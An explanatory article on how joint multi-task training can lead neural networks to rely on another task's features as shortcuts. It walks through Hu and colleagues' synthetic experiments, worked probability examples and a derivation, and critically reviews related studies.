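# Shortcut learning in multi-task neural networks: why joint training can raise training accuracy and lower test accuracy

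## What does it mean for a jointly trained network to learn a shortcut?

Multi-task learning, or joint training, means training one neural network on several tasks at the same time. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs match the correct answers, or labels, on a large set of examples. In joint training, the tasks share some of these parameters. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data because of a correlation that happens to hold there, and fails when that correlation changes. Networks trained on a single task learn shortcuts too, but joint training adds another way to learn them, because the network can use information it extracted for one task to answer another.

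### One network, two tasks

A network might predict two things about a photograph, whether it contains a cow (the cow task) and whether its setting is a pasture or a beach (the scene task). The pairing of cows with scenes comes from *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which first analysed shortcuts of this kind in joint training.

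Most of the network is a shared encoder, which turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the representation. Two small task heads then read that list: one produces the cow prediction, the other the scene prediction. For each task a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and training lowers the weighted sum

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are usually both 1, as Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, note. Each head's parameters affect only that head's own loss. The encoder's parameters affect both, so the encoder has to carry enough about animals for the cow head and enough about surroundings for the scene head. Nothing in this design stops the cow head from using the surroundings.

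To measure how joint training affects the cow task, researchers compare the joint network with a single-task baseline, a network of comparable design trained only on the cow labels. The result can depend on what counts as comparable. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained a network on four vision tasks and found that its total loss was, on average, 10.69% worse than that of four single-task networks, each the same size as the joint one. Compared with four networks a quarter of the size, which together needed as much computation as the joint one, its total loss was 4.86% better. A stricter comparison uses the same encoder in the joint and single-task networks. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) does this for a network that diagnoses engine faults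 and estimates remaining engine life, and reports no measurable difference in accuracy. The benefit was that one model replaced two, with about half the parameters.

Negative transfer occurs when a task's test performance is worse after joint training than under the baseline. The term comes from transfer learning, the reuse of knowledge from one domain in another. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) applies it to cases in which the reused knowledge lowers performance. The term describes this outcome whatever the cause. Shortcuts are one possible cause, and another is gradient conflict, in which the tasks' gradients push the shared parameters in different directions or differ greatly in size.

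### Which test accuracy?

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that a network gets right. Test accuracy is the share it gets right among examples it never saw in training, and it can vary greatly depending on how those examples are chosen. They may come from the same distribution as the training data, as when researchers randomly split one pool of photographs into training and test sets. Or they may come from a shifted distribution, as when the test photographs come from other places, other cameras or another year.

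Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the difference with pictures from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera locations. It misclassified 19% of the pictures that the same cameras took on other days and 41% of the pictures from nine new locations, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to about 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double.

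The distinction also matters for negative transfer. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze test only on data from the training distribution, and find that joint training can do better or worse than single-task training even there. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-MTL*, study distribution shift and measure each task's expected loss on the shifted data minus its expected loss on data like the training set. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, so we can't fully interpret a finding that joint training lowered test accuracy without knowing how the test set relates to the training set.

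### Causal features and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of shortcuts that covers networks of all kinds. It sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same distribution. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the distribution shifts. The intended rule still works after the shift.

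In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the arrangement changed. It had learned to use position, whereas a person would have used shape. No test that kept the arrangement could have revealed this, because both rules give the same answers on those images.

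For a given task, a causal feature is a feature of the input whose relation to the task's label holds in every dataset under consideration. All other features are non-causal for that task. A cow's shape is causal for the cow task. Grass is non-causal for that task, because a cow on a beach is still a cow, but it is causal for the scene task. In Hu and colleagues' model, the label causes its features, much as the presence of a cow accounts for the cow-shaped patch of pixels, so "causal" here does not have to mean that the feature causes the label.

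Not everyone defines shortcuts this way, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it connects the label to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task as intended, and defines a shortcut as a model's use of such a correlation. This definition requires somebody to state the intention. The causal definition relies on stability across datasets instead, but somebody must then say which datasets count. On either definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. In the survey's example of land birds and water birds, the background of a picture is irrelevant to classifying the bird by its body but relevant to classifying it by habitat.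 This causes no difficulty when each task has its own network, but a jointly trained network has to serve both aims with one encoder.

The last term is confounder, which in causal inference means a common cause that makes two variables correlate though neither affects the other. Hot weather, for instance, raises both ice cream sales and crime. The survey warns that machine learning papers often use the word for the shortcut feature itself. The relevant sense for joint training is the one Hu and colleagues use, an unobserved circumstance that determines how strongly two variables correlate and that can differ between datasets.

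### Linking a label to a feature, or to another label

In single-task shortcut learning, a confounder links a non-causal feature to the label. For example, people mostly photograph cows in pastures, so grass predicts "cow". Beery and colleagues found that a commercial image tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an Alpine pasture, but did not include "cow" in its top five tags for cows on a beach.

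Joint training brings in a confounder between two labels. Suppose that most of the training photographs came from a farming magazine, which prints cows in pastures, and from a travel brochure, which prints beaches without cows. The cow label and the pasture label then go together. The way to express this is the label correlation m, the probability that the two labels are equal, counting "cow" and "pasture" as the positive answers. At m = 0.5 neither label tells anything about the other. Here is what 1,000 photographs might look like at three values of m, with the score of a rule that answers "cow" whenever there is grass:

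| | Training set | Balanced test set | Inverted test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cow, pasture | 475 | 250 | 25 |
| Cow, beach | 25 | 250 | 475 |
| No cow, pasture | 25 | 250 | 475 |
| No cow, beach | 475 | 250 | 25 |
| Label correlation m | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of the grass rule on the cow task | 95% | 50% | 5% |

In every column, half of the photographs show a cow and half show a pasture. The datasets differ only in how often the two labels occur together, which changes how well grass predicts a cow. Grass predicts the scene perfectly in all of them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) builds its datasets in the same way, with 95% of the training cases drawn from matching pairs of labels, and then tests on balanced and inverted pairings.

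Grass is therefore linked to cows because it goes with the pasture label everywhere, and the pasture label goes with the cow label in this collection. As long as the two labels are correlated, any feature that is causal for the scene task also carries some information about cows.

In this example the two kinds of confounder overlap more than the contrast suggests. Without the scene labels, the photographs would still show grass next to the cows, and a cow-only network trained on them could also learn the grass rule. The difference joint training makes is in the encoder. Hu and colleagues argue that a cow-only network can discard the background, while a joint network has to keep it for the scene head, and that the number of such features grows with the number of tasks. Their comparison assumes that no confounder links features to the label in the single-task data. As the grass example shows,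 that assumption is hard to maintain when the labels correlate. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether joint training makes the reliance on such features worse.

Cases from practice resemble this one but do not match it exactly. In *ORCA*, Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) studied article recommendation, where one network often predicts both whether a user will click and how long the user will then read. The joint networks pushed their reading-time predictions towards the very short and the very long, while a single-task network did not. Luo and colleagues blame features of clicking that serve as a shortcut for reading time, but also the fact that click labels dominated the training by a ratio of 7.7 to 1, so the case does not isolate the shortcut. A similar problem occurs in networks that list all the objects in an image. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-Label Image Classification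 via Patching-Based Training* (2024) reports that the presence of one object helps the network to recognise others that often occur with it, but also leads the network to report those objects when they are absent.

### Higher training accuracy, lower test accuracy

On two synthetic datasets where the correlation between labels changed after training, Hu and colleagues found that jointly trained networks fitted the training data slightly better than single-task baselines but did worse on the test data. A multi-task shortcut would explain both results, whereas interference between the tasks during training would be expected to worsen the training fit. For example, using grass as an extra clue can help the cow head classify images while cows appear in pastures, but causes errors when they appear elsewhere.

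Joint training often helps, so this pattern is not its normal result. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks to steer along simulated roads and gave some of them eight extra tasks, such as locating the edges of the road. With the same training images, the joint networks' steering error was 16% below that of the best single-task networks and 28% below the single-task average. The advantage disappeared when he shuffled the extra labels among the examples, so it had come from the information in those labels. More recently, in *ProBel* (2026), a study of propaganda detection with a language model, joint training matched or beat task-specific models in most settings, with small losses in marking the exact passages. *MTV* (2026), on general-purpose vision, finds that its training objectives mostly support one another.

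One of Caruana's explanations for the benefit is eavesdropping. A feature may be hard to learn from one task's labels but easy to learn from another's. In a joint network, once training on the second task has put the feature into the shared layer, the first task's head can use it. The cow head uses grass in the same way. The edge of the road, however, is still useful for steering on a road the network has never seen, while grass is of little use for recognizing cows in photographs from somewhere else.

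## What did the experiment that showed the effect find?

To show that a network relies on the wrong features, researchers have to know which features those are, and ordinary photographs don't come with that information. Hu and colleagues found no multi-task dataset designed for studying the problem, so they made two synthetic ones, Multi-SEM and Multi-MNIST. In both, they made the tasks' labels correlate differently in the training data than in the test data. They then compared jointly trained networks with single-task baselines.

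### The two datasets

SEM stands for structural equation model, which computes each variable from its causes plus random noise. Multi-SEM has two yes-or-no labels, a and b. Each label has its own factor, a group of numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose centre depends on that label. The input contains both factors. Factor a is causal for label a and non-causal for label b, and factor b is the reverse, much as grass is causal for the scene task and non-causal for the cow task. The label correlation m differs between the training data and the held-out data, but the description of the dataset doesn't give the two values. They matter because a shortcut loses much more accuracy when m falls from 0.9 to 0.1 than when it falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

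Each Multi-MNIST image shows two digits side by side, taken from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One task is to name the left digit and the other is to name the right one. The left half of the image is non-causal for the right-digit task, because changing the left digit doesn't change the right one. Hu and colleagues made 10,000 images of each of the 100 possible digit pairs. They split the pairs 3:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so the training set has 60 pairs, none of which appears in the test set.

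This gives an unusual kind of label correlation. A left-hand 3 might appear in training beside a 0, 1, 4, 5, 8 or 9, and never beside the other four digits, so seeing the 3 narrows the right-hand digit to six possibilities. With 60 equally common pairs, the best rule that looks only at the left-hand digit predicts the right-hand one correctly one time in six, compared with about one in ten for a blind guess. That rule is always wrong on the test pairs, because none of them appeared in training. The left-hand digit is a much weaker clue than grass was in the cow example, so it would help mainly when the right-hand digit is hard to read.

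### Joint networks against single-task networks

Hu and colleagues report three figures for each network. The third, the spurious ratio, is the share of the network's total sensitivity to its input that comes from non-causal features.

| | Multi-SEM, single-task | Multi-SEM, joint | Multi-MNIST, single-task | Multi-MNIST, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training accuracy | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
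| Held-out accuracy | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.846 |
| Spurious ratio | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

On both datasets, the joint network fitted the training data at least as well as the baseline, but its accuracy on the held-out data was lower by 2.4 percentage points on Multi-SEM (about 26% more mistakes) and 2.8 on Multi-MNIST (about 22% more). The spurious ratio nearly doubled on Multi-SEM and rose by about a quarter on Multi-MNIST. Hu and colleagues conclude that joint training made the networks use more non-causal features, and that this lowered their accuracy once the label correlation changed.

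Saliency maps of the right-digit classifier illustrate the difference by shading each pixel according to how much a small change in it would alter the output. In these maps, the joint network is more sensitive to the left half of the image than the single-task network is. A similar map for Multi-SEM shows that the joint network relies more on the numbers that belong to other tasks. The maps make the spurious ratio easier to picture, but they aren't separate evidence, because they come from the same kind of gradients as the ratio.

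The single-task baselines also relied on the wrong features. On Multi-MNIST, about 26% of their sensitivity fell on the digit that was irrelevant to their task. Their accuracy dropped by 10.7 points between the training and held-out data, compared with 14.1 points for the joint network, so about three quarters of the joint network's drop also occurs without joint training. On Multi-SEM, the share is a little under half (2.5 of 5.4 points).

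### From two tasks to eight

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues repeat the comparison with more tasks. They label this run Multi-SEM.

| Number of tasks | Held-out accuracy, joint | Held-out accuracy, single-task | Gap in points | Spurious ratio, joint | Spurious ratio, single-task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.874 | 2.8 | 0.328 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.861 | 2.3 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
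| 4 | 0.824 | 0.848 | 2.4 | 0.391 | 0.314 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.836 | 2.7 | 0.429 | 0.354 |
| 6 | 0.785 | 0.827 | 4.2 | 0.475 | 0.385 |
| 7 | 0.752 | 0.810 | 5.8 | 0.530 | 0.407 |
| 8 | 0.719 | 0.797 | 7.8 | 0.594 | 0.435 |

The joint network's accuracy falls steadily as tasks are added, as you would expect from Hu and colleagues' argument about the shared encoder. But it trails the baseline by about the same amount with two to five tasks, and the gap grows only from six tasks on.

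The single-task networks also get worse as tasks are added. From two tasks to eight, they lose 7.7 points, about three fifths of the joint network's 12.7-point loss. Each single-task network has its own encoder, so extra tasks can affect it only through the data. Each new task probably does so by adding a factor to the input that is non-causal for all the other tasks.

The single-task decline has two plausible explanations. The single-task networks may also be using the added factors as shortcuts, since these factors are in the input and their labels correlate with the label being learned. The networks may also be fitting noise, because more irrelevant inputs create more accidental patterns in a limited training set. Hu and colleagues make this second argument, which holds even when the labels are uncorrelated. The rise in the spurious ratio doesn't distinguish between the two explanations,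 and some of it comes from the number of tasks alone. If all factors are the same size, a network equally sensitive to everything in its input would have a ratio of 0.5 with two tasks and 0.875 with eight.

An experimenter could separate the effect of sharing from the effect of the input by keeping all eight factors in the input and varying only how many of the tasks the network learns. If the joint network still got worse as tasks were added, joint training would have to be the cause.

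Separate work on the same kind of confounder also suggests that much of the problem lies in the input. Three months before Hu and colleagues posted their paper, Makino, Geras and Cho (2022) described this confounder in *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*. Their example is a set of indoor photographs in which the season makes people wear both hats and scarves but has no direct effect on the image. They trained several kinds of network on pairs of labels, such as hat and glasses, and then adjusted the predictions to discount label combinations that were common in training. One kind of network shared all its layers except the last, and another consisted of two separate single-task networks.

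The adjustment helped more as the test labels differed more from the training labels, and Makino and colleagues found very similar patterns for the separate and the shared networks. If sharing were the main source of the dependence on label correlation, the adjustment should have helped the separate networks much less. This evidence is indirect because the simulated test sets changed how common each label was as well as how the labels combined. The adjustment corrects for both, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to correlation between tasks.

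### How reliable are the figures?

Hu and colleagues report gains in training accuracy of 0.5 and 0.6 points, without error bars. These gains are too small to establish that joint training improved the fit, but they suggest that it didn't make the fit noticeably worse, which is all the shortcut explanation requires.

The main table has no error bars for the held-out comparison either, but for Multi-MNIST the appendix gives accuracy with a margin for each digit. For the left digit, single-task accuracy is 0.871 ± 0.018 and joint accuracy is 0.844 ± 0.019. For the right digit, they are 0.877 ± 0.015 and 0.848 ± 0.018. The averages across the two digits match the main table exactly, so these margins almost certainly belong to the same results.

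If the margins are standard deviations over five runs, for example, the left-digit gap is a little over two standard errors and is probably real. If they are standard errors, the gap is only about one standard error of the difference, and chance could easily produce it. The results for two to eight tasks give some reassurance that the effect is real, since the joint network does worse at all seven task counts and the gap at eight tasks is far larger than any of these margins.

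Hu and colleagues label that run Multi-SEM, but all four figures in its two-task row match the Multi-MNIST figures in the main table to three decimal places, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The main table gives Multi-SEM accuracies of 0.882 for the joint network and 0.906 for the baseline, whereas the two-task row gives 0.846 and 0.874.

Somebody may have copied the wrong figures into that row, or the whole run may have used digits and been mislabeled. The figures in the row fit the rest of the series smoothly, which supports mislabeling. With the true Multi-SEM figures, the single-task spurious ratio would jump from 0.128 with two tasks to 0.289 with three, then rise by only 0.025 with the fourth. However, the accompanying saliency map is for Multi-SEM, which is evidence against mislabeling. The trend from three tasks to eight holds in either case, but it is unclear which dataset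 it describes.

It is also unclear which held-out set the main table reports, because the table labels its figures validation accuracy while the text calls them test accuracy. This matters because researchers use validation data to choose a network's settings, which tends to make validation scores too high. For Multi-MNIST, Hu and colleagues chose the basic settings by searching on the joint network, so any such advantage should have gone to that network. The inconsistent labelling is therefore unlikely to explain the joint network's lower accuracy.

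The two descriptions of the joint network don't agree either. The analysis describes a "shared-bottom" model, with one encoder for all tasks. The paper's benchmark experiments use a mixture of experts, in which each task draws on several shared encoders in proportions the network learns. Yet the joint accuracy on Multi-MNIST is 0.846 in both places. The difference matters because a mixture of experts lets each task put less weight on an encoder it doesn't need, which a shared-bottom model can't do.

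A more basic limitation is that the main table has no score on new examples that keep the training correlation, so a reader can't tell how much of each network's drop comes from ordinary overfitting and how much from the change in the correlation between labels. The experiment also has no version with uncorrelated training labels, which should remove most of the joint network's disadvantage if correlation between the labels causes it.

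### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No independent group appears to have repeated the full measurement of both accuracies and spurious ratios. In the closest follow-up, *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Multi-Task Learning*, Chai, Lu and Wang (2025) rebuilt Multi-MNIST by the same recipe and used it as one of six datasets for comparing remedies. They treat the harm from spurious correlation between tasks as established by earlier work. Wu and colleagues likewise cite Hu and colleagues when arguing that methods for balancing gradients don't control what the shared representation encodes.

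Mueller and colleagues provide independent evidence for the general result, but not for its cause. In one of their experiments, joint training with extra pictures of clothing improved test performance, while joint training with a noisy version of those pictures worsened it. Where joint training made a substantial difference, the joint and single-task networks already differed in test performance early in training, at comparable training losses. A network can therefore do worse on test data without fitting its training data any worse, as Hu and colleagues also found. But Mueller and colleagues' test examples came from the training distribution, so a change in label correlation can't explain the difference, and at least one other mechanism must be able to produce the same pattern.

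In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) found what they call light evidence that training on more tasks improves transfer to corrupted images. This result points in the opposite direction from the run with eight tasks, but it doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues, because corrupting a picture leaves its labels unchanged. If a photograph of a cow in a pasture were blurred, the grass rule would still give the right answer as long as the network could make out the grass.

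## Why do correlated labels make another task's features useful?

As long as two labels are correlated, one task's causal feature can predict the other task's label better than the other task's own features do, so the most accurate rule on the training data is a shortcut. Hu and colleagues prove a version of this in Proposition 1. The arithmetic is easier to follow if we start with binary features.

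### A worked example

Suppose the cows in the photographs are often small or half hidden behind a fence, so a cow-shaped outline (feature A) predicts the cow label (label A) correctly only 80% of the time. Grass (feature B) predicts the scene label (label B) correctly 95% of the time. Both rates hold in every dataset, so each feature is causal for its own task. The two features' errors are independent, and in training the two labels are equal with probability m = 0.9.

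In 1,000 training photographs the labels agree 900 times. Feature B matches label B in 855 of those, and therefore matches label A as well. In the other 100 photographs the labels differ, so feature B matches label A only when it is wrong about label B, which happens 5 times. That makes 860 matches in all:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

Grass (feature B) now predicts cows better than the outline of a cow (feature A) does. Combining the two features doesn't help. They disagree in 284 of the 1,000 photographs, and in those feature B is right 172 times and feature A 112 times. The best rule therefore uses feature B whenever they disagree, which is the same as ignoring feature A.

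| Label correlation m | Accuracy on task A, following feature A | Accuracy on task A, following feature B | Best rule for task A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 80% | 86% | Follow feature B |
| 0.7 | 80% | 68% | Follow feature A |
| 0.5 | 80% | 50% | Follow feature A |
| 0.1 | 80% | 14% | Do the opposite of feature B |

A network that learns to follow feature B at m = 0.9 has a training accuracy 6 points higher than the causal rule's. On test data with m = 0.1, its accuracy is 66 points lower than the causal rule's.

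Feature B overtakes feature A only when m is above about 0.83, but a weaker correlation can still do harm by making feature B useful in training. Classifiers usually output a probability, and the usual training loss rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct answers. At m = 0.7, a cow-shaped outline by itself means an 80% chance of a cow. With grass in the picture the chance is 89%, and without grass it is 65%. The best yes-or-no answer is the same in all three cases, but a network that takes account of the grass has a lower loss, as it does at any value of m except 0.5.

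### The causal feature has to leave something to gain

Feature B is useful only if feature A, the outline, is unreliable. If the outline were right 90% of the time, feature B would overtake it only above m = 0.94. If the outline were always right, feature B would add nothing at any m.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows the role of noise with a linear regression that predicts two correlated quantities from noisy inputs. The fitted model used the correlation to make up for information lost to noise, and its predictions were more strongly correlated with each other than the true values were. On test data with zero correlation, the model's performance dropped to 87.6%.

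An imperfect causal feature is enough to make a shortcut useful in training, but networks can also learn shortcuts for other reasons. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. They found that these classifiers come to rely on spurious features even in easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed. They trace this to a geometric skew and a statistical skew that a spurious correlation produces in the training data. So even when a reliable causal feature removes the incentive described here, a network may still use other features.

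### The same result for continuous features

Proposition 1 deals with continuous features. The labels Y_a and Y_b are now +1 or −1, each equally often, and they are equal with probability m. Feature A is a vector F_a drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean Y_a·μ_a and variance σ_a² in every direction. Feature B follows the same pattern with Y_b, μ_b and σ_b².

The best possible predictor of label A outputs the probability of that label given both features. This probability can be expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that label A is positive to the probability that it is negative. The two features are independent given label A, so their separate contributions to the log-odds add.

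For feature A, the Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−|F_a − Y_a·μ_a|²/2σ_a²). Expanding the square gives the terms |F_a|² and |μ_a|², which are the same for both labels and cancel when one density is divided by the other. The remaining factor is exp(Y_a·r), where r = μ_a·F_a/σ_a². The ratio of the two densities is e^r/e^(−r), and its logarithm is 2r, so the weight on F_a is 2μ_a/σ_a². *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives the same weight for Gaussian features in a single-task classifier.

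Feature B takes one more step, because it depends on label B, which the predictor doesn't know. Write s = μ_b·F_b/σ_b². If label A is positive, label B is positive with probability m and negative with probability 1 − m, so the density of F_b is proportional to m·e^s + (1 − m)·e^(−s). If label A is negative, the two probabilities change places. Adding the contributions gives

log-odds of label A = 2r + log[(m·e^s + (1 − m)·e^(−s)) / ((1 − m)·e^s + m·e^(−s))].

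Feature B drops out only when m = 0.5, because the fraction's numerator and denominator are then equal and its logarithm is zero.

When s is close to zero, the second term is approximately 2(2m − 1)s, while the log-odds of label B given feature B are 2s. When feature B is weak evidence, its weight in the best predictor for task A is therefore 2m − 1 times its weight in task B. At m = 0.9, this ratio is 0.8.

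The second term levels off when the evidence is strong. For m above 0.5, its size never exceeds log(m/(1 − m)), which is about 2.2 at m = 0.9. At that value of m, even certainty about label B gives only 90% confidence in label A, or odds of 9 to 1. The next table converts the second term into the factor by which feature B multiplies the odds of label A.

| Odds of label B being positive, given feature B | Multiplier at m = 0.5 | Multiplier at m = 0.7 | Multiplier at m = 0.9 | Multiplier at m = 0.1 |
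| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 to 1 (s = 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 7.4 to 1 (s = 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 0.24 |
| 55 to 1 (s = 2) | 1 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Certainty | 1 | 2.3 | 9 | 0.11 |

Each multiplier at m = 0.1 is the reciprocal of the corresponding multiplier at m = 0.9. A predictor fitted at m = 0.9 and tested at m = 0.1 therefore multiplies the odds by a factor when it should divide them by that factor. The formula also reproduces the earlier example. A feature that matches label B 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1 for that label, and at m = 0.9 the second term converts these into odds of 86 to 14 for label A.

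This differs from Hu and colleagues' original proof, because a ratio is upside down in the last three formulas of their derivation. As written, those formulas would make a label less probable when the evidence for it is stronger. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) restate the proposition with the same error in *Exploring Transferability of Self-Supervised Learning by Task Conflict Calibration*. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, which only requires that the probability of label A depend on F_b whenever m differs from 0.5.

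The argument is also missing a small step. The proposition is about linear classifiers, which give each feature a fixed weight, but the second term above is a curve that flattens out unless m is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. The result still holds for linear classifiers. The best linear classifier that uses only feature A is never certain of the true label, so a push towards that label would lower its loss. Given label A, the average of F_b is (2m − 1)·Y_a·μ_b, which lies on the side of the true label when m is above 0.5. A small positive weight on feature B therefore pushes the prediction towards the true label on average. When m is below 0.5, a small negative weight does the same.

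### What the proposition doesn't show

The derivation doesn't involve training on label B. It only sums over B as an unknown, and m describes the data. Deleting the scene labels would therefore leave the best predictor of cows unchanged, and a single-task network that sees both features has the same optimum as a joint network. The proposition shows that using the shortcut improves prediction while the correlation lasts, but not that joint networks use it more often than single-task networks.

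A toy example by Makino and colleagues illustrates this without a neural network. The input is a single number x, drawn from one of four Gaussians according to the values of two yes-or-no labels. Makino and colleagues varied the covariance between the labels from −0.2 to 0.2, which for balanced labels is the same as varying m from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept everything else the same. The cut-off on x that best predicts the first label moved as the covariance changed. The distribution of x given both labels stayed fixed, and a rule that used only this distribution kept the same cut-off.

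Trained single-task networks behave as the formula implies. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a dataset whose only task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The label is wrong for a random quarter of the images, so the digit's shape can predict it only 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green, and the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test data (*Fishr*, 2021). These figures are close to those in the cow example, with colour in place of grass. A network trained in the ordinary way on this task alone classified mainly by colour, so it reached high training accuracy but did worse than chance on the test data.

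Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied linear regression with a shared layer and a separate output for each task. They proved that if the shared layer has at least as many outputs as there are tasks, some joint optimum gives every task exactly its single-task solution. So if a task's single-task solution uses the other task's feature as a shortcut, this joint optimum uses it by the same amount. They concluded that the shared layer has to be fairly narrow for tasks to help each other. Their proof is a guide to what sharing changes in a simple linear case, but it doesn't establish anything about the deep networks in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

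Hu and colleagues' contrast between joint and single-task training therefore depends on their assumption that, in single-task data, a label is unrelated to the other task's feature. Under that assumption, the best single-task classifier gives the feature zero weight, and the encoder can drop the feature without losing accuracy. In the cow example, however, where both features are in the input and m is 0.9, dropping feature B would lower the best achievable training accuracy from 86% to 80%.

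Hu and colleagues' baselines also relied on the other task's features. The contrast would be sound if the single-task network received different data, such as photographs cropped to the animal or a collection in which cows were equally common in both scenes.

A further difficulty arises when Guo and colleagues apply the proposition to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels generated automatically from the data. They split each batch of training images into two halves, treat the halves as two tasks, and cite the proposition as showing that features from one task interfere with the other. But the proposition is about a single input that contains both tasks' features, whereas in their causal model each image contains only its own task's features and those the tasks share. The calculation therefore does not obviously apply to their training procedure.

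When joint and single-task networks both receive both features as input, they share the same optimum, so they would rely on feature B equally if they had unlimited data and enough capacity and were trained to that optimum. If joint networks rely on it more, as Hu and colleagues measured, the cause must be the encoder's limited capacity, the limited amount of data, or the path training takes before it stops.

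## Why would joint training rely on these features more than single-task training?

Three mechanisms could explain why joint networks would rely more on features such as grass: the shared encoder gives every head access to every task's features, training favours features that several tasks can use, and a small training set lets irrelevant features gain weight by chance. Each has some support, but no published experiment appears to separate their contributions to the gap that Hu and colleagues measured.

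### The other task's features are already in the representation

A shared encoder has to represent grass for the scene head, so the cow head can use grass without the encoder learning anything new. This explains the extra reliance only if networks tend to use features that are easy to extract and adding a second task makes the features it needs easier to extract.

There is good evidence that networks tend to favor features that are easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training labels) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data with two features and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger number before mixing it into the input. When the less predictive feature was amplified enough, networks relied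 on it more than on the more predictive one. This bias was larger in deeper networks and slight in linear ones.

The same happened with images. When each feature was the colour of a shape, a standard image classifier relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable clue. In photographs of birds against land or water, the classifier used the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on birds shown against the background that didn't match their habitat. Grass also often fills much of a photograph, so it may be highly available even without a scene task.

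Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. In their approximation, the feature with the larger product a·μ has more influence, where a is the amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the less accurate feature has more influence once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's. The result gives only the direction of the bias, since the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative and could be very small.

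None of these experiments changed availability by adding a second task, so applying them to joint training is an inference. The inference is that training the scene head strengthens grass in the representation, which might then affect the cow head much as amplification does. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut label's measured availability rises with its correlation to the true label, so correlated data could make grass more available in a single-task network too.

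In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers to recognise one of three features (shape, texture or colour), then tried to read all three from the network's internal values. Training made the two unneeded features harder to read than in an untrained network, but didn't erase them. Training usually suppressed an unneeded feature even when it was correlated with the target, unless the correlation was very high. A second task that needed the suppressed feature would therefore change what the encoder represents, as the explanation requires.

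Their one multi-task experiment suggests that joint training may not affect all tasks equally. They trained a network to report both an easy feature and a hard one, and its representation closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. If grass is easier to detect than a cow's outline, joint training may harm the cow task more than the scene task.

In the closest direct test, *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues took a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and added a second head that predicts the patient's age. They strengthened, weakened or reversed the age head's gradient, which made the encoder represent age more or less clearly, and then checked how much the network's error rates varied with age.

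One training set was constructed so that patients with the condition were 11.2 years older on average than those without it. Networks trained on it performed less evenly across ages when they represented age more clearly, with a rank correlation of −0.668 between the error in predicting age from the encoder and the unevenness in performance. With a balanced training set, the correlation was not significant (0.116). Even among networks that represented age about equally well, performance varied by an average of 47% per decade of life after biased training and 1.6% after balanced training. Representing age did little harm unless age was also correlated with the label.

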